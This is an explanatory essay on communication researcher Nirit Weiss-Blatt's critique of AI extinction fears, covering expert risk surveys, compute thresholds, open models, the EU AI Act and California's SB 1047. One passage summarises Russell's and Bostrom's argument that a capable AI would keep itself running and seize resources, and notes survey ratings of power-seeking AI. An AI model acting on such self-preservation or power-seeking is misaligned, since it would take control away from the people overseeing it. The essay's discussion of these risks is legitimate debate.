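# Nirit Weiss-Blatt's views on AI risk, moral panic and regulation

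## Who Weiss-Blatt is and which AI harms she treats as real

Nirit Weiss-Blatt is a communication researcher who studies how the media cover technology. She is best known for criticizing the claim that artificial intelligence may wipe out humanity. She considers this fear a moral panic, meaning public alarm out of proportion to the threat, and argues that it draws attention from real harms and produces bad law. Her criticism has not softened, and in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) complained that a documentary then in theaters "absorbs the panic rather than investigates it". But she does take some AI harms seriously, and has named several since 2022.

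According to her curriculum vitae, Weiss-Blatt did public relations for technology and biomedical clients from 2005 to 2009, then reported on Israel's startups and rose to deputy editor. She completed a doctorate in communication in 2016 with a dissertation on tech bloggers' role in the flow of information. From 2017 to 2020 she was a visiting research fellow at the University of Southern California's Annenberg School for Communication and Journalism. She has written for the technology news site Techdirt since April 2021, and in September 2023 she started AI Panic, a newsletter about AI hype and fear. Her degrees are in communication and political science, and most of her arguments concern how claims about AI spread and who makes them.

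Weiss-Blatt's book *The techlash and tech crisis communication* (2021) is about the techlash, the turn in media and politics against large technology companies in the late 2010s. It describes a swing from tech-utopianism to tech-dystopianism. ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank, interviewed her about the book and summed up the change as one from "gushing media reviews" to "a relentless crisis narrative". She sees the alarm over AI as a repeat of the alarm over social media, raised by many of the same people.

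Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement for doing the most good with one's money and time. It became known for charities that hand out malaria nets, but some of its largest donors also fund work on AI existential risk. An open model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Because the developer cannot recall the copies, some safety groups want limits on such releases. Weiss-Blatt opposes those limits.

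### Her guides for journalists

In May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out, Weiss-Blatt published a guide on Techdirt in which she asked technology reporters to be "bullshit detectors and hype slayers". She advised them to be equally wary of overconfident founders who brag about their inventions and overconfident critics who blame those inventions for atrocities. When quoting either, she wrote, reporters should add evidence and other points of view.

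Her example of the first kind was Poparazzi, an app that let users photograph only their friends. Admirers called it brilliant, but she wanted reporters to ask what could go wrong. For the second, she picked an article in which Mark Zuckerberg sits at a "celestial keyboard" and decides hour by hour how angry people will be. She objected that nobody had explained how that would work. She wanted reporters to question lawmakers as well as founders. In her view, some lawmakers propose bills to rein in big companies without thinking about side effects, so reporters should check each new proposal against what earlier laws did. Her later case against strict AI rules starts from that advice.

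In the guide, she also advised reporters to admit when nobody knows how things will end. She was writing about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, but the advice is awkward for anyone who speaks confidently about the future of AI, including those who are confident that a catastrophe will not happen.

Ten months later she turned to AI itself. In *Overwhelmed By All The Generative AI Headlines?* (Techdirt, 2023), she borrowed ten media frames, or recurring ways of telling a story, from the researchers Hannes Cools, Baldwin Van Gorp and Michaël Opgenhaffen. She ordered them from the most favorable to AI to the most hostile and matched each with current headlines.

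| Frame | How the coverage presents AI |
|---|---|
| Gate to Heaven | A utopia in which machines work without human interference and everyone gains |
| Helping Hand | A co-pilot that takes over tasks and frees people for better ones |
| Social Progress and Economic Development | A source of better lives, investment and competitiveness |
| Public Accountability and Governance | Something that people shape and must answer for |
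| Scientific Uncertainty | A black box, with the stress on what nobody knows |
| Ethics | A question of right and wrong, and of limits |
| Conflict | A race between companies or a battle of personalities |
| Shortcoming | A flawed tool that needs human oversight |
| Kasparov Syndrome | A rival that overrules people and takes their jobs |
| Frankenstein's Monster/Pandora's Box | A threat to human existence that escapes control |

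The scheme is useful for sorting headlines but not for judging which are true, since a story that fits the Frankenstein frame may still be right. Weiss-Blatt nevertheless writes that sensationalism exaggerates the benefits at one end of the scale and the dangers at the other. That claim needs evidence about the technology, which a study of headlines does not provide.

She reported that the media used the Frankenstein frame heavily, along with two positive ones, Helping Hand and Social Progress. Other research puts more emphasis on positive coverage. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a Canadian report which found that "tech news tends to be techno-optimistic" and that legacy media quoted very few critics of AI. Most of the studies it reviews predate the generative AI boom, so they do not contradict what she wrote about the headlines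 of early 2023, but they suggest that fear was not the usual tone before then.

Her method later became less even-handed. In her 2025 Freethink article, *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she still asked reporters to avoid the choice between utopia and apocalypse, and called the alternative "AI realism". But she now told them first to ask, whenever a story raises fears of AI out of control, who is warning, what ideas shaped the warning and who pays for the work. She had no matching question for optimists because, she said, they build things while the people she calls "doomsayers" try to stop them. Knowing who funds a speaker helps a reader judge motive, but her 2022 rule of asking everybody for evidence was the better test of whether a claim is true.

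### The harms she accepts

Her fullest account of what AI can do wrong is *AI Art Is Eating The World*, published in Techdirt in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In it, she explained how she had made portraits of herself with an image generator, defended the technology as a help to creative people, and then discussed its dangers.

She began with artists, whose work developers had used to train their systems without permission or payment. She pointed to an illustrator whose style strangers had turned into a popular prompt, so that thousands of people could now copy it almost exactly. Copyright law offered no clear answer on whether a developer may train a model on protected work, or whether anyone can own the copyright in what the model makes.

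The next danger she described was sexual imagery. OpenAI's DALL-E had a few restrictions, but newer competitors had none to stop users from making sexual or violent pictures, and some users soon produced fake nudes of celebrities. Weiss-Blatt tried one of these tools, DreamUp, from the art site DeviantArt. On its page of recent creations she saw pictures of naked teenage girls, which she called "disturbing and sickening". She harshly criticized Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. She wrote that it had released an open-source tool out of a belief in radical freedom, and that the results included pornography and sexual abuse images of children.

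Propaganda came last. She expected realistic fake video within months, and thought it would make people doubt every recording and give propagandists far more persuasive material. Detection software was improving too, and she described an arms race between it and the fakes. The article ends with "Guardrails are needed now." She did not say what the guardrails should be, or whether companies or governments should put them up.

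The worst abuse she describes in this article followed from an open release, and she later defended open models against legal limits. One can want rules against abuse images without wanting to ban the publication of models, but she does not work out in the article how such rules would apply to a tool that anyone can modify. Some of the harms she accepted were predictions. Realistic video took longer than the few months she gave it, and OpenAI released its video generator Sora only in December 2024. The harms she accepted, whether present or predicted, have a route that people can already trace, usually from a person with a tool to a victim.

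Weiss-Blatt extended the list in April 2023, in an article criticizing *The AI Dilemma*, a video lecture on AI catastrophe. She repeated her warning about deepfakes, said it had become even more relevant, and in one sentence added "bias, cybersecurity risks, and lack of transparency and accountability". She gave no example of a biased system and did not estimate how serious any of the problems was.

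Twelve days earlier she had written about two of the same dangers in a different tone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had warned that people could use AI models for large-scale disinformation and for cyberattacks. Weiss-Blatt placed this under "AI Panic Marketing", her name for AI companies' use of frightening claims to make their products seem powerful. Presumably she objected more to Altman using the warning to promote his products than to the warning itself. The same article discussed the psychologist Gary Marcus, who doubted that robots would take over but feared that misinformation would undermine democracy. She decided that he was not a "doomer", her critical label for people who predict that AI will wipe out humanity. Still, a reader of both April articles could not easily tell whether she considers AI-assisted cyberattacks a serious problem or a marketing claim.

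Her later writing does not settle the question. Her Techdirt articles from then until April 2026 do not discuss AI cyberattacks as a harm again, nor do they discuss chatbots and mental health. Job losses appear only in her March 2023 guide, as the frame called Kasparov Syndrome. The recent issues of her newsletter listed on Reletter's *AI PANIC* page, up to June 2026, deal with extinction arguments, media coverage, public opinion and an attack by an activist. None has a title about jobs, chatbots or hacking. She says that panic crowds out the real issues, but these sources contain little about those issues after 2023.

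Weiss-Blatt added one danger in April 2026, when she ended her review of the documentary by calling China's construction of AI infrastructure "a real strategic threat", more worrying than anything in the film. She offered no evidence for the comparison.

### The dispute over data center water

In the same review, Weiss-Blatt rejected AI's water use as a harm, though many critics of AI consider that harm obvious. Data centers, the buildings that house the computers behind AI, often use water for cooling. In the film, the journalist Karen Hao says that people are at risk of running out of drinking water, a claim Weiss-Blatt called highly misleading.

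She began by pointing out that Hao had to correct a water figure in her book *Empire of AI* that was wrong by a factor of 4,500. She referred readers to the writer Andy Masley for detailed rebuttals. The introduction to a podcast interview, Bateman and Masley (2026), puts the error in "a bestselling book", presumably Hao's, at a factor of one thousand. Either way, the mistake was large and damages Hao's authority on the subject, though it doesn't show whether a particular town is short of water.

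Her main evidence comes from Maricopa County, the dry Arizona county that contains Phoenix. Citing *The Washington Post*, she wrote that data centers there used about 905 million gallons of water in a year, while the county's golf courses used 29 billion. The first figure is about 3.1% of the second. She then restated the point "plainly" as data centers taking 0.1% of the county's water, which does not follow from the golf figures. It implies that the county uses roughly 900 billion gallons a year, a total she did not give.

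National figures support her case. American data centers used 17.4 billion gallons of water in 2023, according to The Nation, which is less than the golf courses of one Arizona county use in a year. But the data centers' use had roughly tripled from 5.6 billion gallons in 2014.

Hao warned about people losing their drinking water, which comes from a particular utility, river or aquifer, so the effect of a data center depends on the size of the local supply. The Nation reports that one Meta data center accounts for about 10% of all water use in Newton County, Georgia. A proposed complex in Tucson named Project Blue would use more water than four golf courses, according to Invisible Waters' *The data center crunch*, which also describes data centers in Iowa that draw on ancient groundwater. That groundwater will not refill within a lifetime, so using even a modest share each year leaves less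 for everyone later.

Maricopa County may also be a favorable place to test her argument. Axios' *Arizona emerges as test case for AI's energy and water crunch* (2026) reports that Arizona's water safeguards have helped it manage data centers better than some other states, though a water policy expert cautions in the article that rural areas often have fewer protections.

Weiss-Blatt also argued that most of the water returns to its source unchanged and that closed-loop systems reuse the same water many times. Where that is true, it considerably weakens the complaint about water use. This varies by building, because a plant that cools by evaporation loses the water to the air.

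Her numbers are good evidence against the belief that data centers are draining Maricopa County. They do not refute a claim about local shortages, which depends on how much water a given place has and who else needs it. Hao's claim also has to be judged by local supply and demand. Ten percent of a county's water is a great deal for one building, but it does not show that anyone will run out of water.

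## 2023: why she calls fear of extinction from AI a panic

Weiss-Blatt made her case in three Techdirt articles in 2023. *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* (April 14) describes who spreads the fear of extinction and what they gain from it. *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* (April 26) criticizes a video lecture and the survey it relied on. *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* (December) recounts the whole year. She argues that the predictions lack evidence, that the media reward the most extreme ones, that the people making these predictions profit from them, and that all this draws attention away from real problems.

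Her complaint about evidence was partly a response to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. On March 22, 2023, the institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. It also asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete, and replace us". Weiss-Blatt objected that this was a rhetorical question, that the letter contained no evidence that language models threaten human existence, and that nobody had weighed the downsides of a pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considered the letter too weak. He wrote in Time that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by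 airstrike, a proposal Weiss-Blatt called "the height of hysteria".

The Center for AI Safety published a second open letter in May. Weiss-Blatt summarized it as a claim that AI is "as risky as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories had made the weaker claim that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside those two dangers. She was more careful about the March letter, noting that many who signed it did not believe in existential risk and wanted to draw attention to other problems.

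She attributed the spread of such claims to the market for news. In December she quoted a think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, on how coverage of a panic becomes "a game of one-upmanship", and cited Time's June cover, "THE END OF HUMANITY", to show how far it had gone. Her later Freethink article cites a Guardian writer who said that his piece on AI's worst cases had drawn five times as many readers as the one on its best cases. It also cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, which found that only 13% concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. These are good reasons to think that frightening stories are profitable, but editors would also give a great deal of space to a warning that was true.

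### Her comparison with social media

Her parallel between the alarm over AI and the earlier alarm over social media is mostly about Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, who appeared in the film *The Social Dilemma* and later gave the lecture *The AI Dilemma* with Aza Raskin. She found that both portray technology as having godlike power over people, as a monster with a will of its own, and as the sole cause of every harm. In the lecture, Harris and Raskin call large AI models "Gollem-class AIs", after the creature of Jewish folklore made from lifeless matter.

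This is a fair criticism of Harris's style, but it has little bearing on fear of AI in general. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000, before Facebook existed, so the fear of extinction did not originate in the techlash. Some of the journalists Weiss-Blatt interviewed for her research also thought social media and AI differ. Matthew Hutson of The New Yorker told her that social media is "still just people being people", while AI can potentially have agency. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica was closer to her view, and said that science fiction has primed everyone to expect a machine takeover.

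### Who gains from the fear

She sorts the people who profit into two groups. Companies practice AI Panic Marketing, and her example is Sam Altman, who said the bad case for AI was "lights out for all of us". She thinks such warnings help attract investors and recruits. She adapted the idea from the journalist Joseph Bernstein, who argued in 2019 that alarm over Facebook's power to manipulate voters helped Facebook sell advertising.

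Weiss-Blatt uses the term "Panic-as-a-Business" for people and groups who warn about AI for a living. She considers them worse than Altman, who at least has products to sell, and her main examples are Harris and Yudkowsky.

One of her examples weakens the marketing explanation. She quotes Altman saying in 2016 that an attack by AI was among the ways he and his friends imagined the world ending, and that he kept guns, gold and gas masks. OpenAI had no product to sell then, so he seems to have had the fear before it could help him sell anything.

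Funding is a large part of her reasoning. In December she estimated that effective altruists had spent half a billion dollars on AI existential risk since 2014. That money helps explain how a minority view got so many institutes and so much press, but it does not make the view false. She also quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who compared AI doomism to an apocalyptic religion. Meta stood to lose from limits on AI, though that does not mean LeCun was wrong.

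At the end of her first article in Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt listed six marks of an "AI doomer", and the policy analyst Adam Thierer supplied a seventh. In her account, a doomer:

- makes up fake scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity;
- has no evidence for them;
- has watched or read too much science fiction;
- says that AI's godlike power means someone must stop it;
- believes that only he and a few chosen others can do so;
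- wants frightened people to support his work, with money;
- ignores trade-offs (Thierer's addition).

A person has to meet every criterion, and she wrote that Harris and Yudkowsky do. She didn't say which ones Gary Marcus fails, but his doubts about a robot takeover mean he fails at least the first.

If applied strictly, the rule also leaves out Altman, since he builds AI and was not trying to stop it. Yet her blog page *The AI Dilemma's Panic-as-a-Business* (2023) names him with Harris and Yudkowsky among the "AI Doomers" whom the media promote. A worse problem is that the first two criteria assume what she needs to prove, since nobody can meet them unless the scenarios are fake and the evidence is missing.

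### Distraction and AI realism

Finally, Weiss-Blatt claims that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as deepfakes and bias. She gives no measure of attention to these harms before and after the panic, and some evidence suggests otherwise. New Lines Magazine's *AI hype and panic are two sides of the same coin* notes that the March letter also raised disinformation and the threat of automation to workers. Karen Hao told Weiss-Blatt in an interview, years before their dispute over water, that the long-term worries are "actually based on real short-term worries".

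She recommends AI realism, a middle way between utopia and apocalypse. She says reporters should describe what systems can do, avoid giving them human motives, and repeat neither the companies' boasts nor the critics' frightening versions of them. Her example was Google's claim that one of its models had learned Bengali without being trained on it, when Bengali was one of its training languages.

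This is good advice for reporting on a product that exists. It is less useful for judging a forecast, because a prediction is not more likely to be true just because it falls between two extremes. A 5% chance of extinction would be an emergency, even though it is far from both utopia and certain doom.

### The survey behind "half of AI researchers"

Her best quantitative argument concerns a survey mentioned three times in *The AI Dilemma*. Viewers heard that half of more than 700 leading researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI or from a failure to control it. The figure came from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two major machine learning conferences and received 738 responses, some of them partial, a response rate of 17%.

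Weiss-Blatt went through the anonymized data. AI Impacts had asked different groups of respondents two versions of the extinction question. It asked one group how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and got 149 answers with a median of 5%. It asked another group how likely human inability to control advanced AI is to cause the same outcome, and got 162 answers with a median of 10%. Only 81 people, half of the 162, put the probability at 10% or higher, a count she credited to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

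She is right that "half of AI researchers" overstates this result. The respondents had published at two conferences, some were students, and the field is far larger. The question also covered permanent disempowerment, so Harris was wrong to write on Twitter that half saw a 10% chance that "EVERYONE DIES". Someone who answers 10% also thinks the catastrophe will probably not happen.

The small number of answers is a lesser problem. For a random sample of 162 and a share of 50%, the 95% margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. That would put the true share between 42% and 58%, which is imprecise but not meaningless.

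She does not mention a broader question about how likely advanced AI is to have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. AI Impacts reported that 48% of respondents gave this at least a 10% chance, while 25% put it at zero. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 559 answers to this question, so the 48% is roughly 270 people.

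Non-response is a harder problem, because the 8-point margin accounts only for chance in sampling, not for the 83% of people who never replied. The share of everyone contacted who would have said 10% or more would be below 9% if none of the non-respondents would have said so, and above 91% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but nobody knows how far the real figure is from 50%.

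Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard whose median estimate before the event was about 50%. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. The audience had chosen to come, which probably explains much of the gap, though the wording also differed and AI had advanced in between.

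The closest thing to a reply from the AI safety side is AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers most of Weiss-Blatt's objections without naming her. She writes that AI Impacts showed each person only one version of the extinction questions, chosen at random, so people who left the other versions unanswered had not skipped them. The invitations did not mention risk, and in 2023 about 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. People who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer as everybody else, 5%. This last point is her best, since such people have little reason to join a survey to promote a cause.

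Grace admits that some researchers refuse to take part because of their opinions, although she thinks they are few. She also concedes that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary, because respondents may have other disasters in mind. Weiss-Blatt had made a similar complaint about the word "disempowerment".

Weiss-Blatt also called it no coincidence that the survey had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. This objection was weak when she made it, because AI Impacts had published its nearly identical 2016 survey in such a journal.

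### What the larger survey found

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 and invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. Grace and colleagues received responses from 2,778 people, 15% of those they contacted.

| Outcome respondents had to estimate | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 149 answers, median 5% | 1,321 answers, median 5% |
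| Human inability to control AI causes it | 162 answers, median 10% | 661 answers, median 10% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | Not asked | 655 answers, median 5% |
| Advanced AI has an "extremely bad" long-run effect | 559 answers, median 5% | 2,704 answers, median 5% |

Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The objection about sample size is now much weaker, but the objection about non-response remains because the response rate was even lower.

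Some of the new answers support Weiss-Blatt's argument. On the broadest question, the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, so growing alarm among researchers probably does not explain the headlines of 2023. About 55% of those asked said people's concerns about future AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. The paper also cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, which makes such estimates a poor basis for headlines.

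The survey gives less support to her claim about distraction, because the researchers who responded could worry about both deepfakes and extinction. They rated eleven worrying scenarios, and the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

AI Impacts ran another edition in 2024, but Grace's FAQ still describes the results as "coming soon".

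### Is the fear out of proportion?

Calling alarm disproportionate requires some idea of how large the threat is. Weiss-Blatt gives no estimate of her own in the three articles, but she quotes the writer Michael Shermer, who told Yudkowsky that lightning, deer and peanut allergies were all far more likely to kill him than AI. This implies a very low estimate, but the quotation includes no calculation to support it.

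Experts' estimates of the chance of doom vary enormously. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun at under 0.01%, Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Yudkowsky at over 95%, though they do not all mean the same thing by "doom". According to the updated text of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), users of the forecasting site Metaculus in March 2026 put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, including about 3 percentage points from AI. The coverage of 2023 was a panic if LeCun is right, but if the median surveyed researcher is right, much of the alarm was reasonable, even if some of the headlines were silly.

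In her 2024 recap, Weiss-Blatt pointed to an article by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that such probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. They may be right, but then nobody can be confident that the risk is tiny either. Her criticism works better against people who treat catastrophe as nearly certain. Connor Leahy, of the AI company Conjecture, said he did not expect humanity to survive the century, and the surveys don't support that much confidence.

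She also says little about the reasons behind the fear. In a comment on her December Techdirt article, one reader complained that the site made fun of doomers "but never even hinted at their arguments".

In 2022, AI Impacts presented its respondents with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the main argument. People give a system a goal, but human values are hard to specify, so the goal may leave out something they care about. A capable system has reason to keep itself running and to acquire computers and other resources, because both help it achieve whatever goal it has. While pursuing that goal, it may push everything the goal leaves out to an extreme, even if it is neither conscious nor malicious. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

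The philosopher Nick Bostrom extends the argument to extinction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him pointing out that human bodies contain useful atoms and that people depend on resources a machine could use for other purposes. The same paper quotes a slower version by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, in which humans gradually lose control of many parts of society.

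In the 2022 survey, 58% of respondents called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field, and only 4% said it was not a real problem. But 27% thought it was more valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI. Researchers were also unsure about the part on acquiring power. In 2023, respondents rated how likely some AI systems were to have each of eleven traits by 2043. The median respondent gave only one trait, taking actions to attain power, less than an even chance.

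Much of the dispute is about whether advanced AI will be a tool people control or an agent they cannot control. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had limited exposure to core ideas in AI safety, which may explain some of the skepticism. People may also study those ideas because they are already worried. In 2023 Weiss-Blatt could fairly say that the argument rested on machines nobody had built, since experiments on AI behavior became a larger part of the dispute only later.

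Her explanation that people spread this fear for profit fits Hinton and Bengio poorly. Both won the Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, and both warn that it could endanger civilization. Hinton left a well-paid job at Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, and Bengio was a university professor known for building AI. Neither was advertising a product or had made a career out of fear. They may still be wrong, since people who are good at building AI are not necessarily good at forecasting, but Weiss-Blatt would have to answer their arguments to show that. She mentions neither of them in the three articles, although both had signed the May statement.

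## 2024 to 2026: her case against strict AI rules and limits on open models

In 2024 Weiss-Blatt shifted her focus from fear of AI to the laws she thought it was producing. Her fullest policy argument is *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024), a primer she wrote with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, two analysts who favor light regulation. The three argue that extreme rhetoric pushes politicians toward strict rules, which could stop useful inventions.

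### The technopanic primer

The definition comes from a 2013 article in which Thierer described a technopanic as "intense public, political, and academic responses" to the arrival or use of a technology. It doesn't require the response to be disproportionate, so an intense response to a dangerous technology would also count. The three authors partly accept this, writing that the label does not make a technology harmless, that "algorithmic systems can pose real threats", and that many critics of AI have raised their concerns calmly.

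They list four signs of technopanic in a piece of writing:

- quasi-religious fear of godlike technology or the end times;
- repeated references to dystopian fiction such as *The Terminator*, followed by sympathy for violence or uprisings against the technology;
- calls for sweeping regulation, which may include surveillance of research or military action;
- no mention of trade-offs.

The last sign is a fair test of any proposal, but the third is a poor one because someone with good reasons for a strict law would also show it.

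Weiss-Blatt and her colleagues count bills to show that rhetoric affects politics. State legislators had introduced more than 90 AI bills by midsummer 2023, and by April 2024 there were nearly 600 in the states and nearly 100 in Congress. They do not separate bills about extinction from bills about, say, deepfakes, so readers can tell from the counts that politicians had noticed AI, but not why. They also admit that most governments had not acted on the more extreme proposals. One of their examples of a real restriction is Italy, which blocked ChatGPT for a month over privacy.

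Most of their other evidence is historical. They argue that fear of nuclear weapons spread to nuclear power and held back cheap energy for decades, which is a serious example of the harm excessive caution can do. Their electricity example is weaker. New Yorkers in the 1880s feared overhead wires that really were killing people, and the city made companies move them underground. This targeted safety rule did not stop electricity from spreading.

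They also cite Bertrand Russell, who predicted in 1951 that human life would end within the century unless one world government controlled the major weapons. They write that countries instead managed the danger in a "multistakeholder, voluntary, and (mostly) peaceful manner". That description leaves out binding treaties, international inspections and export controls, so Russell's mistake is a poor argument against regulation, though it is a good one against world government.

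The primer ends with recommendations. Those for journalists and readers largely repeat Weiss-Blatt's earlier advice. The primer advises policymakers to recognize when they are in a technopanic, teach the public how the technology works, and base their rules on actual harms instead of hypothetical ones.

The advice about actual harms matters most for law, and it is the hardest to defend. Governments test drugs and aircraft before the public uses them so that they can find defects before anyone dies. A hypothetical harm can justify a rule if the harm is severe enough and the rule's cost is low enough. The request that supporters of a costly rule show that its benefits are worth the cost is easier to defend.

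### Compute thresholds and open models

A compute threshold is a limit based on the number of calculations, or FLOPs, used to train a model. Weiss-Blatt objects that safety groups set their thresholds so low that they would have covered models already in use. In her December 2024 recap, she wrote that the Center for AI Safety had proposed to ban open models trained with more than 10^23 FLOPs, and that Llama 2, which Meta had released in July 2023, "thus would have been banned".

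Her arithmetic is right. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for every token, a token being a word or part of one. The largest version of Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOPs

That is more than eight times the limit. The smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, took a tenth as much and would have fallen just under the limit.

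The word "banned" is less certain. An essay by the blogger 1a3orn, which Ben's Bites (2024) republished, had made the same charge in almost the same words in January 2024. According to 1a3orn, the center had told a federal agency that "powerful AI systems" could be defined by training compute, for example 10^23 FLOPs, or by size or test scores. 1a3orn concluded that the duties on such systems would effectively prohibit open release. Weiss-Blatt presented this conclusion as if it were the center's proposal.

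Other proposals were more explicit. The table combines those she lists with one described by 1a3orn.

| Who proposed it | Threshold in FLOPs | What would apply above it |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | 10^23, as an example | Duties that 1a3orn considers incompatible with open release |
| Connor Leahy | 10^24 | A cap on computing power |
| Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group | 3 × 10^24 | No open release, by 1a3orn's account |
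| Future of Life Institute | 10^25 | Stringent regulation |
| International Center for Future Generations | 10^25 | A ban on open release |

Weiss-Blatt wrote that all the prohibitions she listed rested on the claim that passing the threshold "would bring DOOM", and that this claim looked more ridiculous with time. A year later, she pointed out that tens of models had passed 10^25 FLOPs.

The reply is that people can support a limit as a precaution against a small chance of severe harm while expecting most models above it to cause no disaster. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, said its threshold would cover fewer than ten existing systems, which described the rule's scope and did not predict that those systems would cause a disaster. Her charge does fit Stop AI, an activist group whose website once warned of doom from any model above 10^23 FLOPs.

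Still, each uneventful release is some evidence that the danger at that scale was low. The proposed limits would also have hindered useful work, since people made thousands of modified versions of Llama 2 and used them in safety research. In hindsight, the 10^23 threshold was much too low.

LawAI, a legal research institute, concedes that any compute threshold will become obsolete, partly because of techniques such as distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. It still prefers compute to thresholds based on developer size, because compute is clear, measurable and verifiable, and it wants laws that regulators can update quickly. This approach addresses the complaint that thresholds become outdated, but it does not help with the sexual images that Weiss-Blatt described in 2022, which came from image generators that needed far less compute than the largest language models.

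Sources also disagree about how many safety groups oppose open models. 1a3orn names several and calls the number "disturbing", but Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes most safety groups as quietly neutral, with a few backing policies that would rule out open models as a side effect. Weiss-Blatt quotes the Center for AI Policy as wanting to "clamp down on open-source models". She also quotes Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, who wanted the government to stop the release of Llama 2, though she acknowledges that he later changed his position. Her evidence shows that some groups wanted limits that would have applied to existing models, but not that the whole field did.

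Weiss-Blatt can cite a bipartisan House task force to support her case against limits on open models. In December 2024, the task force found "limited evidence that open models should be restricted". Its finding was based on the evidence at the time, and more capable models could change that evidence.

### The EU AI Act

Weiss-Blatt presented the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 1047 as cautionary tales. In both cases, she wrote, doomers frightened people, the fear built support for strict rules, and those who had listened later regretted it.

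Her best evidence on Europe comes from Gabriele Mazzini, the EU AI Act's lead author, who said that "the regulatory bar maybe has been set too high" and that some companies might find the law too uncertain to proceed. She also cites a report by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, on how regulation burdens young technology companies, and OpenAI's Sora, which was not available in the EU when it launched in December 2024.

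The timing weakens much of this argument. The act entered into force only in August 2024, and none of its main duties applied yet when she wrote. Draghi was describing the effect of older rules, and Weiss-Blatt herself says in a footnote that Sam Altman was probably referring to both the AI Act and earlier privacy and competition laws. OpenAI opened Sora to EU users about two months later.

Fear of extinction also explains only part of the AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT, mainly to protect safety and fundamental rights. Weiss-Blatt credits Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute with getting general-purpose models included, and the final act puts extra duties on the most powerful of them, using a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. Mazzini's regret is good evidence that the law may be too broad, but not that panic made it so.

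### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was one of its sponsors. Weiss-Blatt wrote that the bill contained "strict developer liability provisions" and that, according to its critics, it would strangle innovation and the open-source community.

The bill was narrower than that suggests. In its later version, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and modified versions of those models that cost more than $10 million to make. The compute threshold was about 119 times the compute used to train Llama 2 70B. Meta's largest open model of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, so it would also have been exempt.

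Developers of covered models had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms. These included mass casualties from chemical or biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. A duty of reasonable care is milder than strict liability, which in law usually means liability without fault.

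Developers also had to be able to shut down a model, but only the copies they controlled. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier draft, called the requirements "not onerous" and assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch".

That reassurance did not address the main problem for open models, which was that the duties of care covered versions made by other people. Meta trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, but it cannot stop somebody from downloading one and removing the refusals. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* concluded that the only way to comply might be to keep a model closed. Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models* expected liability for other people's versions to make organizations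 more reluctant to release models. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, objected to "applying liability to downstream use", as quoted in From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*.

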